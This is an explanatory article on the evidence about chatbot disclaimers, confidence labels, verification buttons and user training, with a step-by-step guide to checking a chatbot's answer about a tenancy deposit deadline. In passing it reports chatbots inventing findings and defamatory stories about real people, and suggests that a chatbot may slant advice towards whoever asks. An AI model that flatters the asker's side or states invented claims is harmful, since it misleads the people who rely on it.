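An experiment published in 2026 tested a disclaimer on 508 adults in Germany. They imagined that a friend had asked about sunscreen containing nanoparticles, then read a chat in which an AI chatbot explained the possible health risks. One group first read the disclaimer, which said that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its answers might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people trusted the chatbot or believed the information. More than half of the participants failed a question about the disclaimer, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the result. People's existing attitudes to chatbots made much more difference.

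The information in that chat was correct, so the experiment suggests that a disclaimer does not put people off a right answer, but it cannot show whether one protects them from a wrong answer. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested the familiar wording on medical students who used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. Blanchard and colleagues report that the warning made no significant difference to how readily the students took ChatGPT's advice.

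Disclaimers may not prompt people to check AI answers. Knor, Reiss and colleagues, in *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, showed 1,417 people in Germany AI answers to questions about the 2024 European elections. People were no more likely to choose to verify an answer with a disclaimer than one without. They were more likely to choose to verify an answer when they already doubted the information.

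Bo and colleagues found a more favourable result. They gave 400 people two hard reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and asked them to count by eye the chickpeas or jelly beans in photographs of two jars. People first answered alone, then received good or bad advice from GPT-4o and answered again. For one group, the advice ended with a reminder that began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". On the LSAT questions, this group used the advice significantly better than the group with no reminder, accepting more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. The reminder did not clearly improve how people used the advice on the jars.

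Even on the LSAT questions, the reminder did not significantly raise the share of correct final answers. Across all groups, people got 36% right alone and 46% with advice. They would have got 62% right if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the advice.

A disclaimer shown under every answer, right or wrong, does not indicate which ones to doubt. If it helps, it probably does so by making people think harder for themselves. The participants in this experiment had just worked out their own answer and could compare it with the advice, but a tenant who asks about a deadline usually has no answer of their own to compare.

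Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning that is usually unfounded. Their participants saw the reminder four times, but a daily chatbot user sees the warning under the chat window far more often, nearly always below an answer that causes no trouble.

### Doubt in the answer itself

A chatbot that expresses doubt about only some answers gives its user more useful information. In 2024 Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested this with medical questions and an AI search tool. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) recounts that first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but...", could make people rely less on the tool's answers. The effect depended heavily on the wording. Participants could also consult other sources, and web searches reduced blind agreement and improved accuracy. But Yazan and colleagues point out that people with the AI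 tool were still less accurate overall than people without it.

A smaller experiment at Aalborg University in Denmark also varied the wording. Three students had 24 people ask a chatbot 20 yes-or-no questions (Witten, 2025, in *AAU Research*). The chatbot sounded either confident or uncertain, and called itself either "I" or "the system". Confident answers generally raised trust, but some people reacted against them. "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately," one said. Others found an uncertain answer more honest. The experiment had too few participants to show how common each reaction is.

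Augenstein describes a much larger test, in which each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of one question and one answer. Some answers were right and others were badly wrong:

| Question | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| How to care for a snake plant | Let the soil dry between waterings and keep it in indirect light or partial shade | Water it every day and put it in direct sunlight |
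| The acceleration of a 2 kg block pushed with a force of 4 newtons, without friction | 2 metres per second squared | 8 metres per second squared |
| The starting dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure | 100 mg twice a day | 500 mg twice a day |

Some people saw no sign of how reliable the answer was. Others saw source icons or a statement of high or low confidence, in words or as a percentage. Before learning which answers were right, people rated accuracy from 1 to 5. They could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, rating right answers 3.78 on average and wrong answers 3.63.

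Among people who saw a confidence level, answers marked high confidence scored 3.77 and those marked low confidence scored 3.62. The low-confidence label reduced belief in right and wrong answers by about the same amount. This was sensible, because the researchers had attached both labels to right and wrong answers alike, and people who could not judge an answer had only the label to go by.

If the effects of the label and the answer simply add up, labels that always matched the truth would have widened the gap between right and wrong answers from about 0.15 points to about 0.3, which is still small on a five-point scale. People might respond more strongly to labels that had proved reliable over months of use, which an experiment with one screenshot cannot test. They might also learn to ignore labels that had misled them, and many of the wrong answers from some current models come with high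 stated confidence.

A confidence label can even discourage checking. In interviews before the experiment, people differed on whether a percentage meant the chance that the answer was right, the share of it that was accurate, or how closely it followed a source. One person took high confidence to mean that the system had done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". A tenant who read "85% confident" that way would have less reason to look up the deadline than one who saw no label.

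Another option is to highlight doubtful words. Bo and colleagues coloured words red or pink when GPT-4o had given them a low probability. On the LSAT questions, people accepted wrong advice less often. They also seemed to accept right advice less often, though chance could explain that change. The probability of a word is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true. A model may give a two-week deadline a high probability overall but split it between the wordings "14 days" and "two weeks", and the highlighting would then mark a correct answer as doubtful.

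### A button for checking

The Penn State experiment that linked a conversational style with greater trust also tested tools for checking an answer. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, ran it online with 477 people, who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent the assistant one question from a prepared list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The assistant's style was either highly conversational or less so, and each person had one of four options:

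- no way to check the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a button that they had to click before continuing
- a button that they could click if they wished

Participants then rated how credible they found the assistant. McVerry reports that the icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check. When clicking was optional, nearly half did so. In an earlier conference abstract, Liao and Sundar reported that checking also weakened the beliefs that machines are especially accurate and that AI is somehow magical.

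People who choose to click the button may differ from those who do not. Someone who already finds the claim about ginger ridiculous has more reason to check it, and would have trusted the assistant less even without the button. Such a difference is likely, because Knor and colleagues found that doubt comes before checking, and Yazan and colleagues found in an experiment that people who trusted chatbots less were more likely to open other websites.

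The required button helps separate the two explanations because the researchers assigned it at random, and everyone who received it had to click, whether or not they had doubts. If these people trusted the assistant less than people with no button, prior doubt could not be the reason. McVerry attributes the fall in trust to clicking in general and doesn't give separate figures for the two buttons. Checking therefore probably lowers trust by itself, but voluntary clickers may have had some of their distrust before they clicked.

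Every answer in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how the buttons would affect trust in a true answer. A check that confirmed the answer might raise trust, while merely suggesting that it needed checking might lower it. The researchers also knew that the answers were false, whereas a button in an ordinary app would have to run a search or consult another model, and either could be wrong.

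Most users can already check a chatbot's answer by opening the sources it links to, but they may not do so. In Knor and colleagues' experiment, people were no more likely to choose to verify an answer when it cited sources, and highly credible sources made them less likely to. The tenant may trust an answer because it links to a government website and never open the link, even if the page gives a different deadline.

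Questions from the chatbot can have a similar effect. A chatbot that asks the tenant where the flat is shows better judgement than one that guesses, but the tenant may then examine its answer less closely. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 180 people making everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock. Half first answered two questions from the chatbot about their preferences. Everyone then received one sound recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement, such as a limit on costs.

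People who had answered the chatbot's questions felt better understood, spent less time reviewing its recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about. This is not a reason for chatbots to stop asking questions, because the researchers planted the same kinds of error in both groups, and in ordinary use a good question should prevent some errors. Zheng and colleagues also cite research in which a different kind of question, designed to make people reason about an answer they had received, helped them recognise flawed claims.

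### Lessons beforehand

Evidence on teaching is more limited, particularly for people without professional training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They assessed six invented patients and could consult GPT-4o, and about 70% did so. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers planted serious errors in some of the suggestions, and this group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

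The course did not fully protect these physicians. But all of them had taken it, so the trial cannot show whether it helped, and physicians without it might have done even worse. The comparison group also received correct advice, so part of the difference between the groups may be because good suggestions helped, rather than because bad ones did harm. A trial of the course itself would assign some physicians to take it and others to wait, then give both groups a mix of right and wrong suggestions.

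A general lesson can change people's opinion of AI without changing what they believe. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Spearing and colleagues tried to discredit AI as a source before people read AI-generated misinformation. People came to trust AI less in general, but the false claims influenced their reasoning about as much as before.

More specific lessons look promising. In 2023 Ángel Cabrera and colleagues gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail, and in three tasks this made them better at spotting its errors and judging when to rely on it. The systems classified images and reviews rather than answering questions in conversation, so the result may not carry over to chatbots. Still, readers who are warned that chatbots often invent references can focus on particular parts of an answer, which a general warning that chatbots make mistakes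 doesn't help them do.

Knowledge may also help in ways that do not involve checking. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who said they knew more about chatbots chose the right answer more often when the chatbot was wrong, although they were not clearly more likely to open other websites. These people may also have been better educated, so a course might not have the same effect.

Lessons might raise people's confidence more than their skill, though this is an open question. Confidence is already high. In Augenstein's survey of 1,000 American AI users, 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers. Of Zheng and colleagues' 180 participants, 143 said they always or often compared options and checked details when working with AI. In a pilot with 21 other people, only six noticed a recommendation that broke a stated requirement,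 and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted the source provided. A course that made people more confident they could spot such errors would be harmful if they still missed them and checked less.

People also learn from experience, though crudely. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people produced diagrams with an AI tool that made errors 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. The more errors people saw, the less they used the tool. Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. Using an unreliable tool less is reasonable, but people can only learn this way from errors they notice. They can compare a diagram with the one they wanted, but may not notice that a chatbot has invented a deadline until a claim fails.

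### Who answers for the mistake

A disclaimer also serves to shift responsibility from the company to the user. If the company advises users to check important information, it can argue that someone who relied on a false answer without checking is partly to blame, whether or not the disclaimer changes anyone's behaviour. Two court cases suggest that the success of this argument depends on who made the error and who relied on it.

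In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger, Jake Moffatt, had relied on a false statement about bereavement fares from the airline's chatbot. The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but the Canadian tribunal did not expect him to check one part of the site against another. It held the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from an ordinary page or a chatbot.

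*Walters v. OpenAI* (2025) had the opposite outcome. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely said that the American radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and in May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for the company without a full trial. It found that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, partly because OpenAI had warned users about false output. The journalist had checked the claim and did not believe it. The court also found that Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault or that he was entitled to damages.

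The two decisions are consistent. Moffatt was a customer who lost money by relying on a company's description of its own policy. Walters was the subject of a false statement by a general-purpose chatbot, and the statement's only known reader did not believe it. Defamation also depends on how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, so a warning is directly relevant. Neither decision binds courts elsewhere, and the Georgia outcome might have been different if the journalist had believed the claim and published it.

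Under the Georgia ruling, a reasonable reader takes a warning into account, yet most people in experiments with general disclaimers behaved much as they would have without one. A court may legitimately consider what readers ought to do rather than what they usually do. But if disclaimers reduce a company's liability more reliably than they reduce its users' mistakes, the company has less reason to look for something that works better.

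People who submit professional work remain responsible for it. Courts have continued to penalise lawyers for invented citations, including in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* in December 2025. Blanchard and colleagues note that judges treat such citations as the lawyer's failure to check the work rather than as excusable errors by a tool.

Advertising can also undo a disclaimer, because a customer who has just read that a chatbot can replace a lawyer has little reason to take seriously a small warning beneath the answer. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, began a campaign against deceptive claims about AI. One target was DoNotPay, which had marketed its chatbot, without evidence, as the equivalent of a human lawyer. The final order of January 2025 included a penalty of $193,000.

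A disclaimer is even less help to people described in a false answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) mentions a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT what it knew about him and received an invented story that he had murdered his children. Warning him about mistakes would not stop another user from reading and believing the same story. European data protection law requires personal data to be accurate, and the privacy organisation noyb has cited the inaccuracy of chatbots' answers in challenging the companies behind them.

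Neither court ruling settles who should bear the loss if the tenant in Leeds missed a real deadline because a chatbot had invented a different one. Like Moffatt, the tenant would have relied on the answer and lost money. But the company behind a general-purpose chatbot does not set the rules on deposits, and like OpenAI, it would have warned its users to check.

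## How to decide which answers to check, and how to check them

Whoever would be liable for a missed deadline, the tenant in Leeds would do better to find the error before the deadline passes. But nobody can check every sentence a chatbot writes. A simple rule helps to decide which answers deserve the effort. Check an answer when:

chance of error × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

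Suppose the deposit is £1,200, the chatbot's deadline has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a tenant who acts on a wrong deadline loses the whole deposit. The expected loss, meaning the average over many tenants in the same position, is 10% × £1,200 = £120. If looking up the deadline takes time that the tenant values at £10, the check is well worth making. It would be worthwhile at any chance of error above about 0.8% (£10 ÷ £1,200).

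The same sum gives very different results for other questions. The losses in the first two rows are rough guesses:

| Question | Loss if the answer is wrong | Cost of checking | Checking pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who played the detective in an old film? | £0.50 | £1 | Never pays |
| How much flour goes into pancake batter? | £4 | £1 | 25% |
| When must I claim my deposit? | £1,200 | £10 | 0.8% |

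The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a more realistic mathematical model of how workers use AI, in which early checks find the obvious errors and deeper ones take more and more effort. If looking at an official page catches 90% of wrong deadlines, it saves the tenant £108 on average and leaves an expected loss of £12. A further check that takes £15 worth of the tenant's time would not be worthwhile, but a £5 phone call would be if it caught at least half of the remaining errors.

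### When the numbers are missing

The 10% is invented, and the tenant cannot find the true figure, because published error rates come from other questions and often from older models. But the tenant only needs to decide whether the chance of error is below 0.8%. In OpenAI's test on ordinary conversations, GPT-5 made a major factual error in 4.8% of its answers even when it reasoned first. The tenant would need a good reason to think that an answer about a legal deadline was six times less likely to be wrong.

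People can improve their estimates of a chatbot's error rate only by checking its answers. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) makes this assumption about its simulated users, who learn the truth about an AI system's answers when they verify them and otherwise form a noisier, more optimistic impression. Someone who often asks about one subject could therefore check a few answers that the rule would let pass unchecked, and count the errors. A short run of right answers proves little, because a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will still give 20 right answers in a row about 36% of the time.

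Some harms, such as a missed heart attack or a deportation, cannot sensibly be given a price. If someone could lose their health, liberty or home because of a wrong answer, the user should skip the calculation and consult a qualified person, and should not delay urgent help to check an answer. It is often easier to judge whether a mistake can be reversed than to put a price on it. The tenant can follow a clumsy letter with a better one, but may have no remedy for a missed deadline. The Gradient Institute advises people not to leave important, hard-to-undo decisions to AI.

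### Five checks, from most to least independent

A check helps only if it can be right when the chatbot is wrong, so checks that do not depend on the chatbot are generally better:

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Open the original source | Invented sources, misquotations and exaggerated findings | Errors in the source, and facts about the user's case that nobody has mentioned |
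| Consult an authority or a qualified person | Wrong rules, overlooked facts and badly chosen questions | The adviser's own mistakes, including any copied from a chatbot |
| Ask again in a fresh conversation | Guesses that vary, and answers shaped by the earlier conversation | Errors the model makes every time |
| Ask a second chatbot | Errors peculiar to one model or its search tool | Errors that several models share |
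| Ask the same chatbot how sure it is | Some slips, if it searches or reasons again | Many errors that it states with confidence |

A good adviser may catch more than you would by checking a source, because an adviser can ask questions. The source comes first here because anyone can open it, usually for free and within minutes.

### Opening the source

In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (November 2026), Illingworth describes asking Claude in April to summarise a study. The summary included a false finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth recognised the error because he had written the study with Kirsten Jack in 2018. They had run poetry workshops for community groups in Manchester and Bristol and analysed the poems to learn what people knew and thought about environmental change. They did not study memory, and the 27% figure appears nowhere in the paper. The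 summary also gave the wrong year.

Anyone who opened the paper and searched it for "27" could have found the error. Rereading the summary would not have exposed it, because the summary was well written and the precise figure made it look checked. Illingworth now asks the chatbot for the original source of every number and every statement he intends to repeat, along with the exact sentence that supports it. He also tells it to mark anything it cannot source as unverified. Sources make checking easier, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, but the user still has to open them, because a chatbot can invent both the source and the quotation.

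Illingworth reports that chatbots have almost stopped giving him invented references. The usual problem now is that they exaggerate what a real source says, for example by turning a correlation into a cause. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, found a similar problem when they tested 14 models on research reports. Among the leading models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims attached to them. Another model graded the results, and the test treated each link as the source for all the unlinked sentences before it in a passage, which may have lowered the scores. Even so, a working link to a relevant page is weak evidence for the sentence beside it.

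A dead link may once have worked, so it does not prove invention either. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested web addresses cited by ten older models and research tools, and found that between 5% and 18% did not open. Between 3% and 13% of all the addresses also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and had probably never existed. A user can look up a dead link in the same archive.

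Sentences with no link especially need checking. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied conversations donated by 613 users of four chatbots and found that claims without support in the search results tended to be less factual. They also gave four models the same 1,000 requests. Searching raised GPT-5.3's average factuality rating from 2.8 to 3.5 out of 5 on the requests where it chose to search, but slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. So even when a chatbot has searched, it is worth opening the pages it found.

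After opening a source, the user needs to check that it is what the chatbot described, that it applies to the case, and that it supports the claim. A genuine statute from the wrong country, for example, would pass the first check but fail the second. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made similar distinctions in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, which reports a test of 300 questions about renting in New South Wales, Australia. A small, older model reached the expected answer 82% of the time, but only 59% of its responses also met the experts' other requirements, such as relying on law that applied to the tenancy and asking for a decisive fact when one was missing.

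### When answers agree

Asking the same question in a new conversation can reveal that an answer was a guess, because the second answer may differ. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested leading models of the time on 500 hard questions based on real court cases. The models sometimes changed which party they favoured when given exactly the same question again. A tenant who got two different deadlines would know that at least one was wrong.

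Matching answers are much less informative. In Ding (2026), *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 answered hard multiple-choice science questions 50 times each. When at least 80% of its answers to a question agreed, the most common answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The questions were chosen for their difficulty, so the figure would be lower for everyday ones, but a model can repeat the same error very consistently.

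A second chatbot seems like a more independent check. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people without legal training often skipped outside checks or turned to another chatbot. How much a second chatbot helps depends on whether the two make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of two models with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.5% of the time (10% × 5%). If the weaker model also makes every error the better one makes, both are wrong 5% of the time.

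Suppose the tenant asks two such chatbots whether the deadline is 14 days, and both answer yes or both answer no. The chance that they are wrong together is:

- with independent errors, 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 85.5), or about 0.6%
- with fully shared errors, 5 ÷ (5 + 90), or about 5.3%

The break-even point for checking the deadline was 0.8%, so agreement would justify skipping the £10 check in the first case but not the second, and the tenant cannot tell which case applies.

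The evidence suggests that different models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on one set of tests. Choosing randomly among the wrong answers would have produced a match a third of the time. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues found that two models from different families accepted the same false claim about as often as two from the same family, though the researchers measured this from the models' internal activity.

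The second chatbot may also be much less reliable than the first. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models without web access and found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions ranged from 57.7% to 90.5%. A weak chatbot will often contradict a right answer, so when two chatbots disagree, the tenant should open a source rather than switch to the second answer.

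Asking the same chatbot how sure it is comes last because it adds the least new information, though it may not work any worse than asking the question again. In Ding's small comparison on 50 science questions, both signals were weakly related to accuracy, and the difference between them could have been due to chance. Either signal can give the tenant a reason to look up the deadline, but not a substitute for doing so.

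### Checks for bias and poor judgement

The tenant can catch a wrong deadline by looking it up, but a biased or thoughtless answer may contain no false statements. To test for bias, the user can change one detail of the question and compare the answers. The tenant might open a new conversation and ask as the landlord: "My tenant wants the deposit back, but the carpet is worn. What can I do?" If the chatbot tells the tenant the wear is normal but tells the landlord it justifies a deduction, it is probably favouring whoever asks.

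Sometimes an unchanged answer is a warning sign. If the tenant changes "Leeds" to "Texas" and gets the same legal advice, the chatbot has probably ignored the location. The result of changing a name is harder to interpret, because small differences, like those in the salary advice to Sarah and Daniel, show up only over many repetitions.

In a stricter version of this test, Gorbett and colleagues give a model a statement and its opposite. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. But a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one also passes, so a consistent answer may still need checking against a source.

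When a chatbot lacks judgement, the user can make up for what it fails to do. Escher and colleagues asked four lawyers to review ten conversations each, based on real court cases. One noted that chatbots did not ask people who had been in car accidents about neurological injuries, although clients tend to mention only what seems most serious, such as broken bones. When other users asked how to stop the forced sale of their home, chatbots suggested ways to do so, such as filing for bankruptcy. A lawyer who works on such cases would first have asked about the owners' finances and whether a delay would help them. The sample is too small to show how common these failures are, but it included leading models from 2026.

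Three requests can reduce the risk:

- **Supply the missing facts.** The user should describe the situation as well as asking the question, including facts that seem awkward or minor.
- **Ask what else the chatbot would need to know.** The list may be incomplete, but it is easier to recognise an important fact on a list than to think of it unprompted.
- **Ask for the case against.** "When would following this advice harm me?" invites the chatbot to question the plan. It may produce weak objections when no strong ones exist, so the user should treat them as points to look into.

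Giving a chatbot more detail also means giving up some privacy. An immigration lawyer in the same study worried about a chatbot that asked for a person's arrest history and whether they had overstayed a visa, because conversations with a chatbot don't have the legal protection that conversations with a lawyer do. The tenant can usually give dates and amounts without names or account numbers.

### The deposit question from start to finish

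The tenant's original message was "My landlord kept my deposit. What can I do?" With £1,200 at stake, a careful tenant could proceed like this:

1. **Consider the stakes.** A missed deadline may be final, so the deadline needs a check. If only a few days might remain, the tenant should phone a housing adviser before doing anything else.
2. **Give the facts.** The new message says that the flat is in Leeds, when the tenancy began and ended, how much the landlord kept and for what reason, and what the lease says about the deposit.
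3. **Ask what is missing.** The chatbot might ask whether the tenant has photographs, a signed inventory or a record of who holds the deposit. The tenant adds these details and asks for advice.
4. **Pick out the claims that matter.** An answer may contain 30 claims, but the money might depend on three: the deadline, which body settles disputes, and what the tenant must send first.
5. **Open the sources.** The tenant asks for a link and an exact sentence for each of the three claims, then checks that the page is current, covers this kind of tenancy in this place, and contains the sentence. An official page is better than a landlord's blog. If the chatbot gives no official page, the tenant can find one with a search engine.
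6. **Change one detail.** In a fresh conversation, with any memory function off, the tenant asks the same question as the landlord and notes where the advice differs.
7. **Ask for the case against.** The chatbot may suggest that the landlord could produce a cleaning bill or dated photographs, which the tenant can prepare to answer.
8. **Consult a person if doubt remains.** An adviser is worth the extra time if the official page is unclear, the lease is unusual or the landlord has a strong argument.

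The tenant should not wait for the chatbot to suggest that last step. Escher and colleagues found that 22 of 23 models recommended a lawyer or other legal help less often in their second answer than in their first, typically by about 13 percentage points.

Asking a second chatbot adds little once the tenant has found the deadline on the official page. If the tenant had asked one earlier and got a different answer, that would have been a reason to check the page, but matching answers would not have justified skipping it.

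### Does checking cancel out the time saved?

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. People tell him that this uses up the time the chatbot saved. He replies that his reputation is worth it. That is a good answer for an academic who publishes under his own name, but it does not show that the chatbot still saves time after checking.

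Suppose the chatbot saves the tenant an hour of reading. Checking all 30 claims at two minutes each would take the whole hour, but checking the three that matter would take six minutes. The objection therefore holds if the tenant checks everything, but is much weaker if they check only those three.

It still holds where nearly every claim matters, as in a list of references. *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a chatbot generates, but only a quarter of the details that a specialised tool extracts from papers it has retrieved. Checking a random quarter of those details will miss any given error three times out of four, so it suits work in which an isolated mistake does little harm. For a short list of references, it may be quicker to use a library catalogue instead of a chatbot.

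Frequent users already seem to check some kinds of answers more than others. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) surveyed 153 people, mostly young and many of them in technical fields, and 68% said they always verify facts, 52% numbers and 37% creative ideas. People who trusted chatbots more were about as likely as others to say they double-checked, so checking need not be a sign of distrust. But they may check less than they say. When Yazan and colleagues recorded what people did, those who trusted chatbots more looked at other websites less.

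Some uses need little checking, because a mistake would be cheap or the user would see it at once:

- suggesting names, presents or party games, since the user judges each idea anyway
- rewording the user's own text, provided the user rereads it for changes of meaning
- finding a forgotten word, song or film that the user will recognise
- writing a spreadsheet formula that the user can test on rows with known totals
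- preparing questions for a doctor or lawyer, who will supply the answers
- satisfying idle curiosity, as long as the user does not repeat the answer as fact

A request may no longer belong on this list if its details change. The Gradient Institute gives meal planning as an example of a low-stakes task, but its guide also mentions a 60-year-old American who developed bromide poisoning after consulting ChatGPT about removing table salt from his diet.
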